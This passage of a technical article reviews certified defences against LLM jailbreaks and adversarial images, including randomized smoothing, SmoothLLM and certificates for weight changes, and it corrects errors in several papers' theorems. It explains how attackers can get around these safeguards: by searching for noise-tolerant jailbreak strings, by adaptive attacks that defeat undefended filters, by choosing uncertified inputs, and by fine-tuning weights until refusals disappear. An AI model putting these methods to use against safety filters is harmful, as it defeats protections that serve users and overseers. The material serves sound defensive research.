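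Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the program hides all of them, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen with the original prompt. In the worst case, it misses every other copy. If the detector flagged a share p of the original's copies, it therefore still flags a share of at least

p − (1 − β^d).

This guarantee is weak at β = 0.1, the noise level Chen and colleagues use for changes anywhere in the prompt. Even if the detector flags every copy of the original, the guaranteed share of flagged copies is 0.1 after one token is replaced and 0.01 after two. A majority vote would certify nothing, so they set the threshold at 0.000046, and the system flags a prompt if the detector flags about one in 22,000 of its copies. The radius still cannot exceed four tokens, because 0.1⁵ is below the threshold.

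### The knapsack bound

Chen and colleagues derive this result from a general method that also works for other kinds of noise. They consider every noisy text the program could produce. Each text has one probability if the program starts from the original prompt and another if it starts from the attacker's version. Among all possible detectors that flag a share p of the noisy copies of the original, they find the one that flags the smallest share of the noisy copies of the attacker's version.

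This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of fixed capacity with the best selection of items. Here the items are texts, the capacity is p, and each text's size is its probability under the original prompt. The goal is to fill the bag while keeping the total probability under the altered prompt as low as possible. The best way to do this is to start with the texts that have the lowest ratio of altered-prompt probability to original-prompt probability. For Gaussian noise, the same rule gives the flat boundary and the usual certified radius for images.

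For example, suppose the prompt is a single word from a five-word vocabulary. The program keeps the word with probability 0.6 and replaces it with one of the other four words, each with probability 0.1. The attacker changes the word.

| Word in the noisy copy | Probability from the original prompt | Probability from the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| the original word | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| each of the three uninvolved words | 0.1 | 0.1 |
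| the attacker's word | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Suppose a detector flags 95% of the original prompt's copies. In the worst case, it flags every copy with the original word, which makes up 60% of the original's copies but only 10% of the altered prompt's. It also flags every copy with one of the three uninvolved words, which together make up 30% of each prompt's copies. The remaining 5% must come from copies with the attacker's word. Flagging half of those copies supplies it, and that half makes up 30% of the altered prompt's copies. Any such detector therefore flags at least 70% of the altered prompt's copies. Hiding words at the same rate of 40% would guarantee only 35%.

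Random replacement does better here only because the vocabulary is tiny. With 50,257 tokens, the program almost never picks the attacker's token, and the guarantee drops to about 35% as well. Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same bound in the limit of an infinite vocabulary.

As with Gaussian smoothing, the minimum is taken over every possible detector, so publishing the weights does not weaken the bound. For the same reason, no better bound can be proved from p alone.

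Chen and colleagues computed certificates for 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, using a million noisy copies of each.

| Kind of noise | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden tokens | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| replaced tokens | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| replaced characters | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

The figures are average certified radii, in tokens for the first two methods and in characters for the third. Small radii are meaningful here because AdvBench requests are short, and replacing a few words can make one harmless. Chen and colleagues estimate by hand that the harmful meaning survives any change of up to 2.12 tokens on average. A detector with a much larger radius would also flag harmless text.

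The low threshold is a more serious limitation. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.1 in six of their test configurations, the average radius fell to zero for both hidden and replaced tokens. A deployed detector would also need many runs to enforce the low threshold. If an attack reduces the share of flagged copies to 0.000046, the defender needs about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flagged. A service that ran ten copies would almost certainly let the prompt through, even though the certificate for the ideal detector would still be true.

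The certificates also cover only replacements, not insertions or deletions. For attacks on the end of a prompt, Chen and colleagues add padding after the request and apply noise to everything except the first ten tokens. With β = 0.25, the average radius for Llama-3-8B is about 6.5 tokens. This is the number of replacements within the noisy region, not the length of an added string. The attack strings in their experiments are 20 tokens long.

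### A certificate with an error in its theorem

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger radii. Their system shows the model the operator's instructions and a random selection of k of the user's N tokens, and repeats this many times with new selections. It masks the user's other tokens instead of deleting them, so the visible ones keep their positions. The model, fine-tuned to work with such fragments, votes each time on whether to refuse. Cheng and colleagues assume the attacker has the weights.

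If the attacker replaces r tokens, the chance that the system hides all of them is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a single token, this is 1 − k/N. The rest of the proof resembles Chen and colleagues' argument for hidden tokens. It shows that the winning answer stays the same if its share of the votes exceeds the other answer's by more than 2(1 − ρ). But the theorem, and the program that computes the radius, require a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by exactly 1.

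The weaker condition, as printed, is wrong. Suppose each copy of the prompt shows the model a random 70% of the tokens, and the model always refuses unless it sees a certain trigger word. It refuses every copy of the original prompt, so refusal has a lead of 1. If the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of the copies show it, and the majority switches to answering. This condition requires a lead of only 0.4, so it would have certified the refusal. Cheng and colleagues describe a model with such a trigger to argue that their bound cannot be improved.

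The lead cannot exceed 1, so the correct condition requires ρ to be above one half, which means that most copies must hide every token the attacker changed.

| Share of tokens shown | Most replacements the proof can certify | Radius reported |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 18.4 |
| 30% | 1 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 6 | 28 |

The last reported radius is a median and the others are averages. These radii also do not follow from the printed condition. That condition allows at most seven replacements when 70% of the tokens are shown and each prompt gets 100,000 runs, as in the experiments.

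Showing only 10% of the tokens makes a real certificate possible, but the model then scores 34.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. With 90% shown, it scores 68.3%.

Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence, with 70% of the tokens shown, reduced the success rate of an attack called GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%. GCG searches for a string to add to a harmful request. These rates were measured, so the error in the theorem doesn't affect them, but they describe one attack on one set of prompts. The proof gives no valid guarantee at this setting, so another attack could do much better.

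### A guarantee for fragile attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) protects the model's answer rather than a separate detector's verdict. The system makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each and runs the model on all of them. A second program labels each response as harmful or not. The system takes a majority vote on these labels and returns one of the responses that agrees with it.

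This works against GCG because its strings are fragile. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of prompts with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2. Randomly changing 10% of a string's characters in certain ways cut the success rate to below 1%.

The certificate turns this observation into an assumption. An attack string is "k-unstable" if it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that the attack fails on a single noisy copy. With five copies, the defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least three, which has probability

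10α³(1 − α)² + 5α⁴(1 − α) + α⁵.

For α = 0.8, this gives 94% protection, but for α = 0.4 it gives only 32%. Adding copies makes the more probable outcome more likely to win the vote, so it increases protection only if α is above one half. With 101 copies and α = 0.4, protection drops to about 2%.

The value of α depends strongly on k. In Robey and colleagues' example for Llama 2, the prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. If the system changes 10% of the characters, α is about 0.78 for k = 8 but only 0.39 for k = 10. If the attack string tolerates two more changed characters, the protection that five copies provide therefore falls from 93% to 30%.

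Robey and colleagues define k with respect to a particular model, because the same number of random changes can disable a string on one model but not on another. Someone who can test the model can look for strings that tolerate more changes by randomly altering candidates and checking which ones still work. Having the weights makes this search easier, but queries may be enough. In a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list 34 attack methods, 28 of which work without the target's weights.

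Robey and colleagues tested an attack aimed at their defence. They optimised strings against a simplified version of SmoothLLM, because the real one does not provide the gradients that GCG uses. These strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. This is evidence about only one attack, so it does not prove that the assumption holds for all strings.

Random character changes can be used without such an assumption. In the last row of their results, Chen and colleagues certify detectors under the same kind of noise, with a bound that holds for every string within the radius. The bound covers only about three characters, at the very low threshold, and doesn't cover the answer the model would give.

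Fluent jailbreaks violate the assumption without any special search, because a role-play scenario keeps its meaning after a few typing errors. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open-weight models. On average, 13.33% succeeded without a defence and 15.17% with SmoothLLM, which raised the rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Erase-and-Check left the average almost unchanged at 13.16%, however many tokens it removed, because these prompts have no added ending to delete.

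### Two later versions of the guarantee

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the success rate of attacks declined gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero at some k. They therefore replace Robey and colleagues' assumption with a weaker one, under which an attack string may still work with probability up to ε after k or more changes. In their example for GCG on Llama 2, a fitted curve falls below 5% at six changed characters, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05.

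This describes real attacks better, but the guarantee still depends on the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate the curve on two models with seven billion parameters each, using GCG and PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to write fluent prompts. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other attacks and models. They also assume that the attacker has only black-box access, doesn't know the random seeds and doesn't adapt the string to the noisy copies.

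The measured curve is an average over many strings, but the theorem assumes that the limit ε holds for the particular string the attacker uses. If 5% of strings always survived the noise and the rest always failed, the average would be 5%, but an attacker who submitted one of the surviving strings would succeed every time.

Lin, Niu and colleagues' defence, published in May 2026, adds a repair step. After disrupting each copy, the system rewrites it as normal text, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. Their theorem guarantees protection with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each of N copies with probability

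α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

The paper's bound requires α to be at least 0.887 for 95% protection with ten copies. The paper calls this bound tight, but an exact calculation shows that about 0.70 is enough, because the system also refuses when the vote is tied.

The theorem makes no assumption about k, but it does assume that α is high enough, which again depends on the attack, the model and the noise. To show that enough noise achieves this, Lin, Niu and colleagues write

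α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq,

where q is the share of the prompt that the system disrupts, and they call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant would only limit how fast α can change. This inequality requires α to grow at some minimum rate, so it assumes that more noise always weakens the attack by a certain amount.

Their experiments show that the condition can fail. When they let PAIR adapt to the defence, 22% of attacks succeeded on Vicuna, 16% on GPT-3.5-turbo, 12% on Qwen2.5 and 2% on Llama 2. If the model had refused every copy with probability 0.887 or more, the expected success rate would have been at most 5%. The defence still greatly reduced the success rate for most of the models. Without a defence, PAIR succeeded on 98% of prompts with Vicuna and 56% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

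They did not test any white-box attack that adapts to the defence, arguing that such attacks need gradients and that their system provides none. But Chen and colleagues' attack on other defences needs no gradients, and adding gradients made it weaker.

### Defences without certificates

Chen and colleagues used that attack on four defences that have no proof of robustness. One rejects prompts that look statistically unusual, and the other three add text to the prompt that encourages the model to refuse. The researchers added a string of 20 tokens to each of 50 harmful requests. They tested three open models, once with strings optimised against the undefended model and once with strings optimised against the complete defended system.

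| Defence | Requests refused, attacker ignores the defence | Requests refused, attacker targets the defence |
|---|---|---|
| filter for unusual text | 70–100% | 0% |
| examples of refusals in the prompt | 94–100% | 0% |
| reminder to behave responsibly | 86–100% | 0% |
| optimised safety text | 86–100% | 0–2% |

Chen and colleagues call these tests black-box and white-box, but the attacker could work on the undefended model in both, and only access to the defence differed. Keeping just the added text or the filter secret would therefore have been enough to produce the good results in the first column, which collapsed when the attacker had access to the defence. Chen and colleagues counted refusals by looking for standard phrases, so a response without such a phrase was not necessarily harmful.

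Three defences that use random noise, including SmoothLLM, still refused 62–88% of requests in the white-box test. Chen and colleagues warn against treating these rates as the defences' true robustness, because random answers can make an attacker's search fail even when successful strings exist. They expect the true figure to be much lower, since 20 added tokens are enough to change what a request means. The certificates cover far smaller changes, so they cannot establish the true figure.

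### When the stable answer is unsafe

As with images, a certificate can apply to a wrong judgement. If a detector misses nearly every noisy copy of a harmful request, a certificate could guarantee that it also misses all slightly altered versions of that request.

SmoothLLM's vote has the same limitation. If the model gives a harmful answer to most noisy copies of a prompt, the system returns one of those answers, and adding copies makes this more certain. In Pratap and colleagues' tests, IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56 of the 100 jailbreak prompts without a defence and 49 with SmoothLLM.

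Language also makes it harder to choose the input a certificate should start from. An attacker of an image classifier usually starts with a real picture and makes changes too small to notice, whereas a person writing a jailbreak can choose every word. A radius of two tokens around a known harmful request covers that request with any two tokens replaced, but a paraphrase that changes ten words may lie outside the radius and still have the same meaning.

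## What an attacker with the model can do while the certificate holds

An attacker who steals the weights cannot make a true certificate false. The attacks of Jin and colleagues exploited certificates that rounding had already made false. With the weights, an attacker can look for inputs that have no certificate, or for harmful changes larger than the certificates cover. They can also alter their own copy of the model, and the certificates don't apply to the altered copy.

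### Choosing an input that has no certificate

Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 60% at radius 0.5. If the attacker receives a random picture and may change it by up to 0.5, the classifier will be right at least 60% of the time, however good the attack is.

The guarantee is much weaker if the attacker can choose the photograph. With the model, the attacker can run the certifier on a collection of photographs, discard the certified ones and submit one of the rest, for which the 60% figure provides no guarantee. Finding a photograph without a certificate takes 2.5 attempts on average, and a collection of ten contains at least one with a probability of 99.4%.

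An uncertified picture may still be robust, but the attacker can test that offline too. If an attack within the limit exists for only half of the uncertified pictures, the attacker needs five photographs on average to find a vulnerable one, instead of 2.5. The operator sees only the picture that works. An attacker who has copied the model by querying it can search in the same way, though less reliably.

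Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the usual robustness score is an average over the data, not a worst-case guarantee. They also ask who chooses the starting input in realistic attacks. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to show that match. A group banned from a building, however, needs only one member whom the face recognition system fails to recognise. If each of ten members independently has a 60% chance of being a certified case, the chance that all ten are certified cases is about 0.6%.

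In the simplest attack in their paper, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Using more noise in randomized smoothing to certify larger changes causes the classifier to get more unaltered pictures wrong, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds in a separate passage that designers should weigh errors on unaltered pictures against errors under attack by how often they expect attackers. In one comparison he cites, a model trained to resist attacks was worth its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

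*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) defines a game in which the attacker picks N different starting pictures from a given set, alters each within a limit, and is scored on the share that fool the classifier. If 60 of 100 pictures have certificates, an attacker who must alter all 100 can score at most 40%, but one who has to alter only 40 can choose those without certificates and may score 100%. The paper also notes that a white-box attacker gains nothing from queries, since they can compute the classifier's answers themselves. An operator who monitors queries may therefore never notice the search.

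### Refusing to answer without a certificate

The operator can certify every input on arrival and abstain if certification fails. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, recommend this over relying on a test-set score, which is uninformative once an attacker changes the mix of inputs. But they warn that the attacker can then try to cause abstentions, each of which sends the input to a fallback that may be slow or expensive, such as a human reviewer.

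Lorenz and colleagues planted a backdoor during training that makes the certifier fail to certify inputs that contain a trigger. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to reduce the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. They stress that a sound certifier's guarantee cannot be broken, and their attack leaves it intact.

An attacker with the weights can sometimes make the system abstain without a backdoor. Suppose a system using the two-number classifier answers only when the certified radius is at least 0.5. Moving the input (2, 1) by 0.6 towards the boundary reduces its radius from 1 to 0.4, so the system abstains even though the classifier would still choose A.

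The original input needs a radius of 1 for the system to keep answering after any change of length up to 0.5. A radius of twice the allowed change is always enough for Lipschitz certificates and for the ideal smoothed classifier, because the radius shrinks by at most the distance the input moves. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, 37% of pictures meet this standard, compared with 49% for a radius of 0.5.

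### Wrong answers with large certificates

An attacker can move an input so far that the wrong answer gets a certificate, and certifying every input does not prevent this. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that such changes can be hard to see. In one example, an ImageNet picture had a certified radius of 0.13, and the altered version got a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.24.

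The Shadow Attack puts no fixed limit on the size of the change it makes to a picture. It penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in average colour, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently, so the change is mostly a soft lightening or darkening. The attack adjusts this change over 300 steps, using 400 noisy copies of the picture, until the base model assigns most of the copies to the same wrong class.

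An invisible change to an image can have a large Euclidean length if it affects every pixel. Brightening an ImageNet picture by one step out of 255 is invisible, but it changes 150,528 numbers and has a length of about 1.5.

| Pictures | Noise level σ | Average radius, original | Average radius, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
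| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered pictures have larger radii on average than natural ones, but this is not true of ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten target classes there to save computation, so a fuller search might find larger radii. On CIFAR-10 the altered pictures clearly do have larger radii on average, and an operator who demanded a larger radius would reject many natural pictures before the altered ones.

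The paper also reports attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained so that interval bounds could certify their predictions. With certificates for changes of up to 8 brightness steps per value, about 33% of the altered pictures got a wrong label and a certificate, while only about 28% of natural pictures got the right label and a certificate. For changes of up to 2 steps, the attack's success rate is unclear because the paper's table implies 46% to 50% but its text gives roughly 15%.

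None of this contradicts the theorem. Suppose the original picture has a certificate of radius r for the right class, and the altered one has a certificate of radius s for a wrong class. No picture can lie within both certified regions, because the classifier would have to give it two different answers, so the two pictures must be at least r + s apart. In the example with radii of 0.13 and 0.24, the change must have been at least 0.37 long, nearly three times the radius certified for the original. An attacker who obtains a larger misleading certificate must have gone further outside the input threat model.

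Ghiasi and colleagues agree that the certificates are technically correct, but they object to treating a certificate as a sign that the label is right.

### Using radii to guide the search

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, use certificates to find smaller harmful changes. Their attack has two stages:

1. While the answer is still the original one, move in the direction that most reduces the leading class's advantage. Make each step longer than the certified radius, because a shorter one cannot change the answer.
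2. Once the answer is wrong, compute the radius there and move back towards the original input by slightly less than that distance. The certificate guarantees that the answer stays wrong. Repeat until there is little left to gain.

In the two-number classifier, suppose the attacker starts at (2, 1) and moves a distance of 1.5 to (1.1, −0.2), where the answer is B with a certified radius of 0.5. The attacker can then move 0.49 back toward the start without checking that the answer is still B, ending 1.01 from the start, just outside the original certificate. Without the radius, the attacker would have to try several points along the line to find which still give B. The certificate for the wrong answer therefore saves work, but it doesn't allow a change shorter than 1.

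Cullen and colleagues tested their attack on smoothed ResNet-18 networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at noise levels of 0.5 and 1. They compared it with the established attacks projected gradient descent (PGD), Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack and DeepFool. The attacker knew the noise level and could compute gradients through the model. They report that their attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and that its median change was more than 10% smaller. The 74% is probably a difference in percentage points, since on most of the datasets their attack found the smallest change many times as often as PGD, the next best.

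| Pictures | σ | Success rate, new attack / PGD | Found the smallest change, new attack / PGD | Median change, new attack / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 73% / 19% | 2.02 / 2.17 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 97% / 3% | 2.23 / 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 87% / 4% | 0.83 / 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 92% / 3% | 1.26 / 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 84% / 13% | 1.14 / 2.05 |
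| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 63% / 35% | 1.43 / 3.42 |

The ImageNet medians are the hardest to interpret, though they look the most impressive. They include only successful attacks, and the new attack succeeded on far fewer pictures than PGD, perhaps mainly the easy ones. The results for digits and CIFAR-10 are better evidence because the success rates are similar. The new attack was also faster, taking about half a second per CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.5, against 2.2 seconds for PGD. It also beat PGD in a smaller test on a digit network with interval-bound certificates.

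Every successful change was still longer than the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was typically 56% longer, so a picture with a radius of 0.5 would be misclassified after a change of about 0.78. Defenders can use such figures too, because the distance to the nearest wrong answer lies between the certified radius and the length of a successful change.

Certified radii also help an attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible with one limited change. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, attacked networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, by adding or removing a fixed number of links. They estimated how many altered links each node could certifiably withstand and concentrated the attack on the nodes with the lowest estimates. With 20% of the links changed, this made existing attacks on the Cora citation network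 5.6% to 12.2% more effective in relative terms. Giving the nodes random weights made the attacks less effective, so the estimates carried useful information.

Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, did the same for networks that label every pixel in an image. Their attack reduced pixel accuracy by up to 50% more than PGD did, in relative terms. The defender published no certificates in either study, so the attackers computed the radii themselves by adding noise and counting the answers. Qu and colleagues could do this even without the weights. They attacked ordinary networks, for which the radii were only a guide to weak points.

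### Whether to publish certificates

Cullen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that operators should keep certificates highly confidential, along with the vote shares, from which anyone who knows σ can compute the radius. In a 2025 position paper, they likewise recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They fear that the word "guaranteed" will lead users to neglect other protections. They accept in principle the objection that even a partial guarantee improves security, but expect that in practice the result will often be "security theatre".

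Keeping the radii confidential does not protect against an attacker who has the weights, because that attacker can run the certifier on any input, as the operator does.

The case for confidentiality is stronger when the attacker can only query the defended system. Suppose the two-number classifier returns its radius with every answer. The attacker gets a radius of 1.00 at (2, 1), 1.06 at (2.1, 1) and 1.08 at (2, 1.1). The second input therefore matters more than the first, in the ratio 4 to 3, which gives the direction of the shortest attack. The radius at (2, 1) gives the length of that attack from there. If the system had returned only labels, all three answers would have been A, and the attacker would have learned almost nothing.

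The 2024 experiments show that using certificates improves a white-box attack, in which the attacker can already compute gradients through the model. They don't test whether publishing certificates helps an attacker who lacks the weights. Cullen and colleagues leave the effect of withholding certificates to future work, but they expect that it would make attacks considerably harder without stopping an attacker who trains a substitute model.

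Withholding certificates also prevents outsiders from checking them, and honest users need to know when an answer has no certificate. An operator could instead report only whether the answer is certified at one fixed radius. An attacker could still find the edge of the certified region, but would need more queries.

Knowing exactly where a certified region ends does not create a harmful input inside it. Even critics of certification accept this, and Cullen and colleagues state that their attack does not compromise any individual certificate. However, a radius does not show whether a label is right or an input is clean. Radii are therefore worth hiding from people who lack the model if honest users lose little as a result, but the proof does not depend on keeping them secret.

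For some users, the choice of how to measure changes matters more than this dispute. Cullen and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker who measures changes differently from the defender may find a harmful change that is small by the attacker's measure but lies outside the certificate. For example, brightening a whole ImageNet picture by one brightness level exceeds a Euclidean radius of 1.

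### Changing the weights instead of the input

Someone who has the weights can also edit them, for example by training a downloaded language model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. A certificate for the original model does not apply to the altered copy.

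Weights can also change by accident or through an attack on the computer that runs the model. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists deliberate bit flips, radiation faults in aircraft and spacecraft electronics, and rounding weights to save memory. The paper points out that certification research has concentrated on inputs, and studies how hard it is to decide whether any allowed change to the weights could make a network unsafe.

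At (2, 1), the two-number classifier computes 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 5. If each of the numbers 3, 4 and −5 falls by at most δ, the result falls by at most 2δ + δ + δ = 4δ, so the answer stays A as long as δ is below 1.25. This is a certificate for weight changes at one input. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as a flipped bit that turns a stored 0.01 into a number above 10³⁶.

For large networks, Chen and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to the weights. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and consider the model's average score on a fixed test, with scores between 0 and 1. If the average is at least p before someone changes the weights, and the change has Euclidean length d, then the average afterwards is at least

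Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This is the formula for vote shares in ordinary smoothing, applied to weights instead of pixels. It holds for every change of that length, including one an attacker chooses with full knowledge of the model.

One example is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. With σ = 0.003, it scored at least 0.9 on a test of refusing harmful requests. The guaranteed score falls to 0.61 if the weights move a total distance of 0.003, and to one half at 0.0038. Spread evenly over seven billion weights, a distance of 0.0038 changes each one by less than a twenty-millionth. One step of ordinary fine-tuning can change each weight by a hundred-thousandth, which adds up to a total distance of about 0.8, more than 200 times 0.0038.

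The model tolerates random changes to its weights much better than targeted ones. Chen and colleagues tested it with noise at σ = 0.01, which moves the weights by a total distance of more than 800. They conclude with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave its refusal score unchanged. But a small step in the most damaging direction they found destroyed the abilities they tested. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals is also a targeted change, so the result for random directions does not rule out that attack.

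Training can make a model more tolerant of noise. Chen and colleagues trained a small model of 127 million weights, adding noise to them at every step, and it later lost less of its ability during fine-tuning than models trained in other ways. For a given score, doubling σ doubles the distance the guarantee covers. In the Qwen example, σ would still have to be hundreds of times larger for the guarantee to cover even one ordinary fine-tuning step.

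The guarantee also applies only to the model with noise in its weights, so someone has to keep adding the noise after the weights are changed. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers could do this, and could reject any update that moves the weights too far. An attacker with a private copy has no reason to add the noise or limit how far the weights move. Even on the company's servers, the bound covers an average score on a fixed set of requests, so an attacker could make the model answer one request while barely lowering the average.
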